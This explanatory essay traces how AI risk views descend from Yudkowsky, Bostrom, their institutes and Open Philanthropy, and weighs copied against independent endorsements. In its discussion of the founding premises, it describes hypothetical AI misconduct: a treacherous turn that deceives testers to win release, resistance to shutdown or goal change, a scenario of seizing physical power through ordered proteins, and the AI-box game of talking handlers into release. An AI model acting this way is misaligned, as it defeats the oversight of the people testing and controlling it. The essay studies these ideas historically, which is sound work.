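# How far AI risk researchers' views descend from a few founding writers, institutes and funders

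## Why does it matter where researchers got their views?

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes hold this view. How much their agreement should persuade others depends partly on where they got it. A hundred researchers who learned the view from the same few books and teachers provide weaker evidence for it than a hundred who reached it separately. Much of the concern goes back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the institutes they founded and, from 2015, one large funder.

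Marius Hobbhahn's career is an example of how the view can spread. In 2015, in his first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. Asya Bergal (2026) tells this story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, along with others about people who now work on AI safety. Hobbhahn studied computer science and cognitive science, then took a master's in machine learning and began a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning, as he told the Tübingen AI Center for *Meet our Alumnus*. Bergal writes that the master's and doctorate were preparation for safety work. The ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists a 2022 grant of $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside the doctorate. In 2023 he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, the covert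 pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. By that autumn, Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* counted him among the field's leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic now include Apollo's tests in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

The book's influence on Hobbhahn is easy to overstate. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he named people he looked up to, the personal grants, a training programme called MATS, and the donors who gave Apollo its starting capital, but not *Superintelligence*. Bergal also chose the stories to encourage more people to work on bringing others into the field, admits to cherry-picking, and had the AI model Claude write most of the summaries. Hobbhahn's path is real, but his story doesn't show how many others took it.

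### The founding network

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, their institutes, two blogs and the funder can be called the founding network. Its oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, according to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky realised that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in itself. The institute moved most of its research to what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It took its present name in 2013. From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI, at first for the blog Overcoming Bias. These posts led to LessWrong, the community blog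 around which the rationalist community grew.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. It was planned to last three years but stayed open until 16 April 2024. *Superintelligence* was an FHI book, and so was *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's survey of threats to humanity's survival. On its farewell page, FHI claims to have helped start the fields of AI alignment and AI governance. It also claims a part in the beginnings of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. FHI is not a neutral source on its own influence, but the list gives an idea of how many later movements and fields had some connection with one small group at Oxford.

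The large grants came later. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that has drawn most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It co-funded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. On 6 May 2016 its leader, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that risks from advanced AI would become a major priority that year. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that only a few organisations were working to reduce those risks, that most had connections to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. So a funder who knew the field well described it as small and closely connected just before it grew. Grants then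 strengthened those connections. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The funder, where Bergal works, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Five ways for views to be linked

"They all got it from the same place" can mean several different things.

The simplest way researchers can come to share a view is deference, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons. Hobbhahn described something close to this when he told Bergal that the people he looked up to "nudged" him towards AI safety because they thought it important. Researchers can also each read and weigh the same argument. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. He and Hobbhahn started from different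 books, but both books came out of FHI.

Researchers can also reach the same view from shared evidence. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter, and anyone could watch those models improve, whatever they had read. People who already hold a view may also seek out others who share it. Max Nadeau, now a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for the process to go well. He had no idea that anyone was working on it, and found the community only at college. Finally, researchers may depend on the same funder. Hobbhahn said his grants left him with "no excuse anymore", because they settled his worries about money and a stable career. Such a grant can determine which of the people who hold a view get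 to work on it full time, even if it changes no one's mind.

Most careers mix several of these, and people may not be able to separate them in their own case. Deference is particularly hard to notice in oneself, because a person who has heard an argument many times can repeat it fluently without having tested it. *If you don’t feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, a forum post for people in the field, proposes that readers write down what they believe about the risk and why, without looking anything up. Wherever they get stuck, they have been taking an assumption on trust.

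### Five endorsements, independent and copied

A short calculation shows roughly how much the links matter. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Likelihood ratio*, an online explainer from Arbital, uses a murder mystery as an example. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance that he used a knife; if Mrs White were the killer, the chance would be 5%. Finding that the killer used a knife therefore favours Plum over White by 25 to 5, a ratio of 5. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the starting odds are multiplied by that ratio.

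Suppose an argument for AI risk has a 10% chance of being sound before anyone examines it, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a competent researcher who examines it will endorse it two times in three if it is sound and one time in three if it is not. An endorsement is then twice as likely if the argument is sound, a likelihood ratio of 2, so one endorsement doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. Each further endorsement doubles the odds again if the researchers judge independently.

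| Independent endorsements | Combined ratio | Odds that the argument is sound | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Five judges, each wrong a third of the time, have made an unlikely claim probable. But the multiplication is legitimate only if their opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the truth of the matter, learning one judge's opinion gives no further information about another's. Good judges tend to agree even if they have never met, because they are often right, and that kind of agreement does no harm. To test for the harmful kind, suppose we know for certain that the argument is unsound, and then hear that Anna has endorsed it. If she and Ben worked separately, this should not make us think Ben is more likely to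 have endorsed it too. It should if Ben takes his opinions from Anna, or if the same misleading passage is likely to have fooled them both.

Now let Anna examine the argument while the other four copy whatever she decides. Once Anna has endorsed it, the other four are certain to follow, whether the argument is sound or not. Each of their endorsements has a ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The combined ratio is 2 and the chance is 18%, exactly as if Anna had spoken alone. (Philosophers dispute whether copied opinions must always be worthless; David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies it.)

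Real groups fall somewhere in between. If each of the four copies Anna half the time and otherwise judges alone, each one's endorsement has a ratio of 5 to 4. The five endorsements together then have a ratio of about 4.9 to 1, and the chance is about 35%. Copying half the time therefore removes more than half of what independence would have added.

Selection can make agreement as uninformative as copying does. If a group admits only people who already endorse an argument, its members will be unanimous whether or not the argument is sound, so their unanimity has a ratio of 1. Each of them may have reasoned carefully and alone before joining, but an outsider doesn't know how many other people examined the argument and were not persuaded. A funder who supports only believers creates the same problem. Shared evidence is a milder problem. If five people correctly read the same test results, their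 agreement is good evidence of what those results are, but very weak evidence that another set of tests would come out the same way.

The 10% and the ratio of 2 are made up for the example. Nobody knows either number for actual AI researchers, or how much copying there has been. A history of the field can help with the question of copying.

### The genetic fallacy

In the copied case, the chance still rose from 10% to 18%. Someone who took the five researchers for independent judges and then learned about the copying should lower their estimate from 78% to 18%, and no further. Dropping below 10% because the argument started with a blogger or a philosopher with odd interests would be the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines this as judging whether a claim is true solely by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry illustrates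 the mistake with smoking bans. Nazi Germany had one, but the evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on what the Nazis thought about it.

Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) argues that a belief's origin can leave it unjustified without being evidence that it is false. Suppose a man believes something because of an answer from a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. His belief may well be unjustified, but the toy is right about half the time, so its answer is no evidence that the belief is false. A source counts against a belief only if it is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning wrong much more often than right, and he thinks such sources are rare. Someone who wants to reject AI risk concern because it came from LessWrong would therefore have to show that the writers there were wrong so regularly that their believing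 something was a reason to doubt it. Showing that they lacked credentials or had strange ideas about other things would not be enough.

Klement's analysis also leaves room for one fair criticism. People often argue that if so many experts believe something, the best explanation is that it is true. Klement points out that this is itself an argument from the origin of a belief, so a different account of the origin is a proper reply. A critic can therefore answer "look how many of them agree" with "they all read the same book", though this doesn't address the book's arguments.

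Yudkowsky took much the same position before most of the field existed. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he recalls that the chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have since confirmed the structure. Where evidence that clear is missing, he writes, people do need to consider where an idea came from, though technical arguments take priority if there are any. Concern about AI risk still partly lacks such evidence, because researchers can test how present models behave but can't run the catastrophe as an experiment. Yudkowsky advises anyone who begins to doubt a source they once relied on to doubt everything that grew from it, without rejecting it all outright, and his own readers could apply that advice to him.

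He also warns against being too quick to accept a story about origins that discredits a belief one already dislikes, and the sceptics' views need the same scrutiny. In the example above, a researcher rejects an unsound argument twice as often as a sound one. Five independent rejections would lower the chance that the argument is sound from 10% to about 0.3%. If four of the five sceptics had copied the fifth, it would fall only to about 5%. Computer scientists can learn to dismiss AI risk from a supervisor they admire, and some work for companies that sell AI systems. Anyone who discounts the believers' views because of deference or their source of income also has to ask how many of the sceptics reached their views independently.

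## What did the founding writers argue between 2000 and 2014?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom built up the case for AI risk in a book-length report, several papers, hundreds of blog posts and finally *Superintelligence*. By 2014 the case had six main premises.

1. Orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
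2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation.
3. Fragility of value: human values have many parts, and an AI that served most of them but missed a few could still produce a future that people would hate.
4. Fast takeoff: machines that improve themselves could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks.
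5. Treacherous turn: an AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to get its way.
6. Decisive strategic advantage: the first superintelligence could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world.

Orthogonality and fragility are reasons to think that a very capable AI could end up with the wrong goals. Instrumental convergence explains why wrong goals would bring it into conflict with people, and the treacherous turn explains why tests might not reveal them in time. Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage are reasons to think its builders would not get a second chance. If AI improves slowly and no single system gets far ahead, they may still get the goals wrong, but they have time to notice and try again.

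### Friendly AI, 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would stay helpful to people however intelligent it became. He spent much of the text arguing against the science-fiction idea that machines would resent their makers and rebel. People put themselves first, he argued, because evolution favoured individuals who did. Nothing similar has shaped an AI, and complicated instincts don't appear in source code by accident. If someone punched a young AI on the nose, it might calculate that hitting back would be useful, but it would feel no urge to.

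That argument removes one reason to expect hostility from an AI. It also removes any reason to expect kindness, but in 2001 Yudkowsky was more interested in the absence of hostility. He even played down an example that later became a standard warning. In that example, an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into computers and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky presented this as something a sceptic might bring up. He replied that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has done wrong, so the answer might be to build an AI that fully understands whatever lets people know this.

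His views on speed and power were already close to his later position. His default scenario was a single AI, designed to improve itself, that quickly became superintelligent and developed nanotechnology, machinery that can build things molecule by molecule. The first such AI would at least potentially have "nearly absolute physical power" over the world.

Yudkowsky also recommended planning for the worst. In his example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will come, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted designers of Friendly AI to think like the engineer, and to assume a takeoff within weeks or hours, no chance to recover from a serious mistake, and an AI that could hide its unfriendly thoughts if it tried. He said that he also considered the very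 fast takeoff the most likely one. He did not say that hidden thoughts were likely, and listed them only as something to design for. That distinction is easy to lose when an idea passes from one text to the next.

Simple arithmetic supported the caution. An AI that runs a city's traffic could affect a few million lives, while one with nanotechnology could affect billions. A strict utilitarian would therefore give a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology AI as much weight as the certainty of the traffic AI. Yudkowsky said he was not that strict, but he accepted that high stakes can justify preparing for an unlikely case.

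### Paperclips and smiley faces, 2002 to 2004

Bostrom came to the subject through a wider interest in what could end or ruin humanity's future. In a 2002 paper he defined existential risks as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His list included a badly programmed superintelligence, and he gave almost the same example as Yudkowsky's sceptic. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

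In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose programmers had mistakenly made manufacturing paperclips its top goal. It would convert the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, credits this paper with introducing the example.

The short paper also outlines most of the other premises. Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to stop anyone from interfering with it. He also explained why it would keep the goal it started with, using the example of a true friend, who would not turn himself into someone who wanted to hurt you because he doesn't want you hurt. Bostrom meant this as reassurance that a superintelligence that started out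 friendly would stay friendly, but by the same reasoning, one that started out wanting paperclips would go on wanting them.

He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if someone built a superintelligence, very carefully, as soon as possible, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

The fragility of value goes back to Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and that would act where those wishes agreed. He chose such a roundabout method because he thought that nobody could write the values down directly. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many parts:

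U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible state of the world, and each part scores it for one thing that matters to people, such as safety, liberty or fun. If a programmer gives an AI ten moral principles that, with great luck, match the first ten parts, the AI will give no weight to the other 235. If safety was on the list and liberty was not, it would sacrifice any amount of liberty for the slightest gain in safety. Yudkowsky compared the result to *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's 1947 story about robots that protect people from all harm and leave them no freedom. He admitted that human minds don't really use formulas like this one.

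He also thought that most programmers would fail well before that point, by training the AI on a stand-in for what they wanted. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This example was apparently aimed at Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had suggested teaching machines to recognise and value human happiness from facial expressions. Yudkowsky now wrote that careless builders were "just gonna kill ya". He confessed that at sixteen he had believed a powerful enough self-improving machine would need no guidance, and that he was twenty before he admitted there was a problem.

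### The chapter and the blog posts, 2006 to 2009

Yudkowsky's best-known academic publication of the period is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In a draft from August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) told readers that he had found no major works on the topic to cite, so he apparently didn't consider Bostrom's short 2003 paper a major work.

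The chapter is mainly about how badly people predict minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with the whole human species in one tiny circle. Two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Asking "what would I do if I were that intelligent?" is therefore a poor way to predict what an AI would do. He also warned against assuming that a machine would do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it won't unless something gives it a reason to. LessWrong has a page on this example, titled *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*. The warning also applies to pessimists, since the ability to kill everyone isn't a motive for doing so.

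Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a goal unrelated to people could destroy them without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He was still using that line years later to explain instrumental convergence to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to know whether he accepted it.

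The chapter also describes how a program without hands could gain physical power. The program learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories, has someone mix them, and gets its first crude nanotechnology within about a week. Yudkowsky said he had made this scenario up. He used it to argue more generally that whichever mind first passed some threshold could settle the future for everyone else, as humans had done for chimpanzees.

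In 2008 he addressed the remaining objections in posts on Overcoming Bias. A common one is that a really intelligent machine would see that killing people is wrong. In *Ghosts in the Machine* he replied that this imagines a sensible little person inside the program who reads the instructions and refuses the bad ones. He argued that there is only the program, and it will not understand freedom unless its builders have made it able to. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, from June 2008, made the broader claim that no argument could persuade every possible mind.

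*Value Is Fragile*, a post from January 2009, gave the third premise its name. In it, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. The example assumes that the machine pushes its goals to the limit and that nobody can correct it along the way; a more moderate machine missing the same value might only be tedious to deal with.

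### Hanson's objection to a fast, local takeoff

Members of the founding circle disagreed about takeoff. In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky debated it on Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, the economist who had started the blog. Hanson taught at George Mason University but was also a research associate at FHI, so he was part of the circle. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff.

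Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to be fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, meaning that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson mostly agreed that it could be fast. Farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, and he thought machine minds could do so again, with output doubling in weeks. He expected the first such minds to be copies of human brains running on computers. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected the speed-up to spread across many firms and countries that traded with one another.

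To make the point, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It tells investors that it has found a set of tools, each of which helps to improve the others. It plans to work in secret, steadily increasing its ability to improve, and then emerge to take over much of the world economy. Most investors would laugh, because real companies buy nearly all their tools from other companies, and their own inventions soon leak out or go on sale. Hanson asked why an AI project would be any different.

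Yudkowsky answered that no company has been able to redesign its engineers' brains. An AI that improved its own design would be a better designer in the next round, and he expected this loop either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. He thought steady progress at a human pace was the least likely result. He also cited evolution, which had turned an ape's brain into a human one with fairly modest changes and produced a species that other apes could not compete with.

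Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what intelligence consists of. If it rests on a few deep insights, one team might find the last of them and race ahead. But no team will have everything it needs if intelligence consists of thousands of separate skills and stores of knowledge, and each will gain more by trading these than by hiding them. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky gave Bayes nets, a compact mathematical method for reasoning about uncertain causes, as an example of a deep insight. Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method, because he distrusted new concepts coined for an event nobody had seen and preferred ideas from economics that people had tested on past growth. Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide because human brains had stayed the same throughout it.

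Neither man changed his mind, and they debated again in person in 2011. Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* included a section on local and distributed explosions, which ended by calling the subject an open problem. People who had read the same material could reach different conclusions, at least about this. But Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that machine minds would overturn the economy, and neither man's main scenario was a neural network trained on vast amounts of human writing.

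### Bostrom's two theses and *Superintelligence*, 2012 to 2014

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave orthogonality and instrumental convergence the wording that most later writers use. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. He found support in the philosopher David Hume's argument that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not rely on it. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. So even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in that sense.

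Yudkowsky's version was less careful than Bostrom's, which could leave open whether moral internalism is true. Internalism is the view that anyone who grasps a moral truth thereby has some motive to act on it. In the summary he gave Caplan, Yudkowsky included the claim that this view is false.

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis so cautiously that, given his definition of intelligence, it is close to true by definition. He pointed out in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't mean that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis also doesn't show how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce bad goals. For that, the argument needs the fragility of value or a similar premise.

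Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence by considering each kind of means separately. An agent with a goal that lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It is also more likely to reach the goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop others from changing the goal. Bostrom listed exceptions. An agent might alter its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its goals was to become more compassionate. He claimed only that "many" intelligent agents would probably seek these means, across a wide range of goals and situations. He credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 papers.

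*Superintelligence* (2014) brought the premises together, with a simple model of takeoff. The rate at which a system's intelligence I increases equals the optimisation power O, roughly the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, divided by the recalcitrance R, which is how hard further improvement is:

dI/dt = O / R

Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O grows with I. Suppose O = cI, where c is a constant. If R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement makes the next one harder, so that R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear. If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that R falls in proportion as I rises, growth is faster than exponential, and the formula makes intelligence infinite within a finite time. The outcome therefore depends on how R behaves, which nobody had measured. Bostrom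 judged that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive. In terms of the formula, Hanson's objection is that O may come mostly from the rest of the world rather than from the system itself.

Bostrom also named the treacherous turn. Suppose developers keep a new AI in a closed test environment and plan to release it if it behaves well. An AI with good goals will behave well, but so will an AI with bad goals that understands the situation, because it needs to be released. Good behaviour is then about equally likely from either AI, so the developers learn almost nothing from the test. The deception requires an AI that has lasting goals, knows it is being tested, plans beyond the test and can hide what it is doing. An AI that lacked any one of these would probably give itself away early, while people could still switch it off.

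Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other resources, large enough for complete world domination. The argument that a project could gain one depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project that starts a few months ahead of its nearest rival will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, rivals can copy, spy, hire away staff or form alliances. Anyone who accepts Hanson's view of takeoff therefore has much less reason to expect one system to take over the world.

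### Old ideas and new ones

Much of this material was older than either writer. The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in 1993. The ideas about nanotechnology came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who supplied an admiring quotation for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and legends of golems that follow orders too literally are centuries older. Even the treacherous turn had appeared in fiction. *Timeline of AI safety* lists *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel in which a computer worm fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

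Yudkowsky's main addition was to treat the machine's goals as an engineering problem that people could start work on before the machine existed. In 2001 he divided it into getting particular decisions right, building an AI able to learn what is right, and building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the last task was unique to Friendly AI. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had already talked about matching machines' goals to human ones in a book published in 1979, but Yudkowsky made the problem his institute's main work. The additive argument for fragile values also seems to have been his own. Bostrom added the general theses and noted their exceptions. He also added the concept of existential risk, which put AI on the same list as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Together they joined scattered warnings into one argument in which each step gave a reason to worry about the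 next.

### One source or two?

The two men shared an audience from early on. Bostrom and Hanson both wrote in the 1990s for the extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of life extension, space travel and intelligent machines. In spring 2001 Yudkowsky sent that list a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, saying he was circulating it "in the community first". He had another list, SL4, for discussing the far future, where in June 2004 he defended his new theory of volition against a reader named Michael Roy Ames. Two years later, in the draft of his chapter for Bostrom's volume, he thanked Ames first, then Bostrom, Hanson and Hibbard.

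Bostrom in turn borrowed from Yudkowsky, citing *Creating Friendly AI* in 2003 on why a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He also suggested that an AI confined to a text connection might talk its handlers into releasing it, and mentioned preliminary experimental evidence for this. The evidence was Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which he played the AI and a volunteer tried to keep him locked in. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two games in 2002, and Yudkowsky got out both times. He never published the transcripts. Readers who found the claim in a philosopher's paper could easily have mistaken it for support independent of Yudkowsky.

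The exchange continued for another decade. Bostrom opened his 2012 paper with a long quotation from Yudkowsky's chapter. The two also wrote a paper together, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers both safety and the moral status of machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed coherent extrapolated volition at length and used both the smile example and the Riemann hypothesis example, this time as serious warnings.

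| Premise | Early version in these texts | Later name or fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Yudkowsky, 2001; Bostrom, 2003 | Bostrom, 2012 |
| Instrumental convergence | Bostrom, 2003, on keeping one's goals | Bostrom, 2012, after Omohundro |
| Fragility of value | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yudkowsky, 2009 |
| Fast takeoff | Yudkowsky, 2001, after Good and Vinge | Bostrom, 2014 |
| Treacherous turn | Yudkowsky, 2001, as a design assumption | Bostrom, 2014 |
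| Decisive strategic advantage | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Bostrom, 2014 |

Yudkowsky often had a rough version of an argument first, and Bostrom usually wrote the version that academics could cite. But they did not copy each other's conclusions. Bostrom had published on superintelligence in 1998, before Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence built soon. A year later, Yudkowsky was warning that careless builders would kill everyone. Bostrom's narrower theses also show that he had checked the steps of the arguments himself.

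Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's opinions are still not conditionally independent. Even if a fast takeoff were impossible, Yudkowsky's belief in it would make it more likely that Bostrom believed in it too, since they had read the same futurists and each other's drafts. Bostrom's agreement has some value as a second check on the reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that the two had considered the right scenarios. They drew those scenarios from the same material, so on that question they are best counted as one source. A researcher won over by *Superintelligence* and another won over by the LessWrong posts have mostly been persuaded by the same argument.

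## How did a sceptical funder come to make AI risk a priority in 2016?

Holden Karnofsky knew the founding network's arguments for nine years before he made AI risk a priority, and for much of that time he advised donors against supporting MIRI. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and met several people close to MIRI. Karnofsky says his early contacts, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, pointed him to Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk. He tells the story in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal document from 2016. He had an interest in sounding reasonable because he was explaining his own foundation's spending, but readers can check much of the account against what he wrote at the time.

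From the start, it seemed possible to Karnofsky that AI could become very powerful, and he saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values. Beyond that he felt unqualified to judge, so he looked at who agreed with MIRI and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He treated this as the most important fact about the institute. He reasoned that experts probably had strong arguments against its ideas and weren't bothering to reply, so he deferred to them without having heard from them. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that MIRI was not a strong choice for a donor.

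### The 2012 critique

By 2011 more people were asking Karnofsky about donating to MIRI, and he was looking for the argument that might explain the experts' silence. That year he discussed one possible argument with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. Karnofsky published it on LessWrong in 2012, along with several other objections, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

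Karnofsky's best-known objection was that MIRI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. As he defined them, both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and he expected the same of advanced AI. If he was right, the arguments from instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn would be much weaker, because both depend on a machine pursuing goals of its own.

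Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier than for an agent, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. Another commenter, a systems administrator, described writing programs that answer a question and then, once their answers are reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. A third noted that people might follow a long, complicated plan from a tool without understanding it, and so do everything an agent would have done.

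On a different point, Karnofsky was more pessimistic than MIRI. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if MIRI built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal and a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or unimportant, since AI could develop in many other ways.

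The rest of the critique was about the institute itself. Karnofsky wrote that it had few achievements and that its two famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its specific views. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky also thanked Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna for comments on the draft. Four years later Amodei was advising him on AI, Beckstead was investigating a grant to MIRI, and Tuna and her husband were the funder's main donors. So several people close to the 2016 decision had also seen the case against MIRI early on.

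### Why had the experts said nothing?

According to Karnofsky, the most important change between 2012 and 2015 was in how he explained the missing endorsements. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no worked-out reasons for dismissing the risks. In early 2014 his team began a short investigation and interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. By June his best guess was that AI researchers had done little about the risks because they hadn't looked into them, and that work on them might well be useful.

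*Superintelligence* came out later that year, and Karnofsky calls its reception the most dramatic reason he changed his mind. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it restated MIRI's arguments more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But it got a lot of favourable attention. Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", so a mainstream researcher now sided with MIRI on at least that question. The published criticisms didn't persuade Karnofsky. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which makes it unlikely that those colleagues had quietly refuted them years before.

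Open Philanthropy then paused its investigation to wait for a conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it invited no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Karnofsky did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad. But the letter and the reports from the conference convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because the talks were private.

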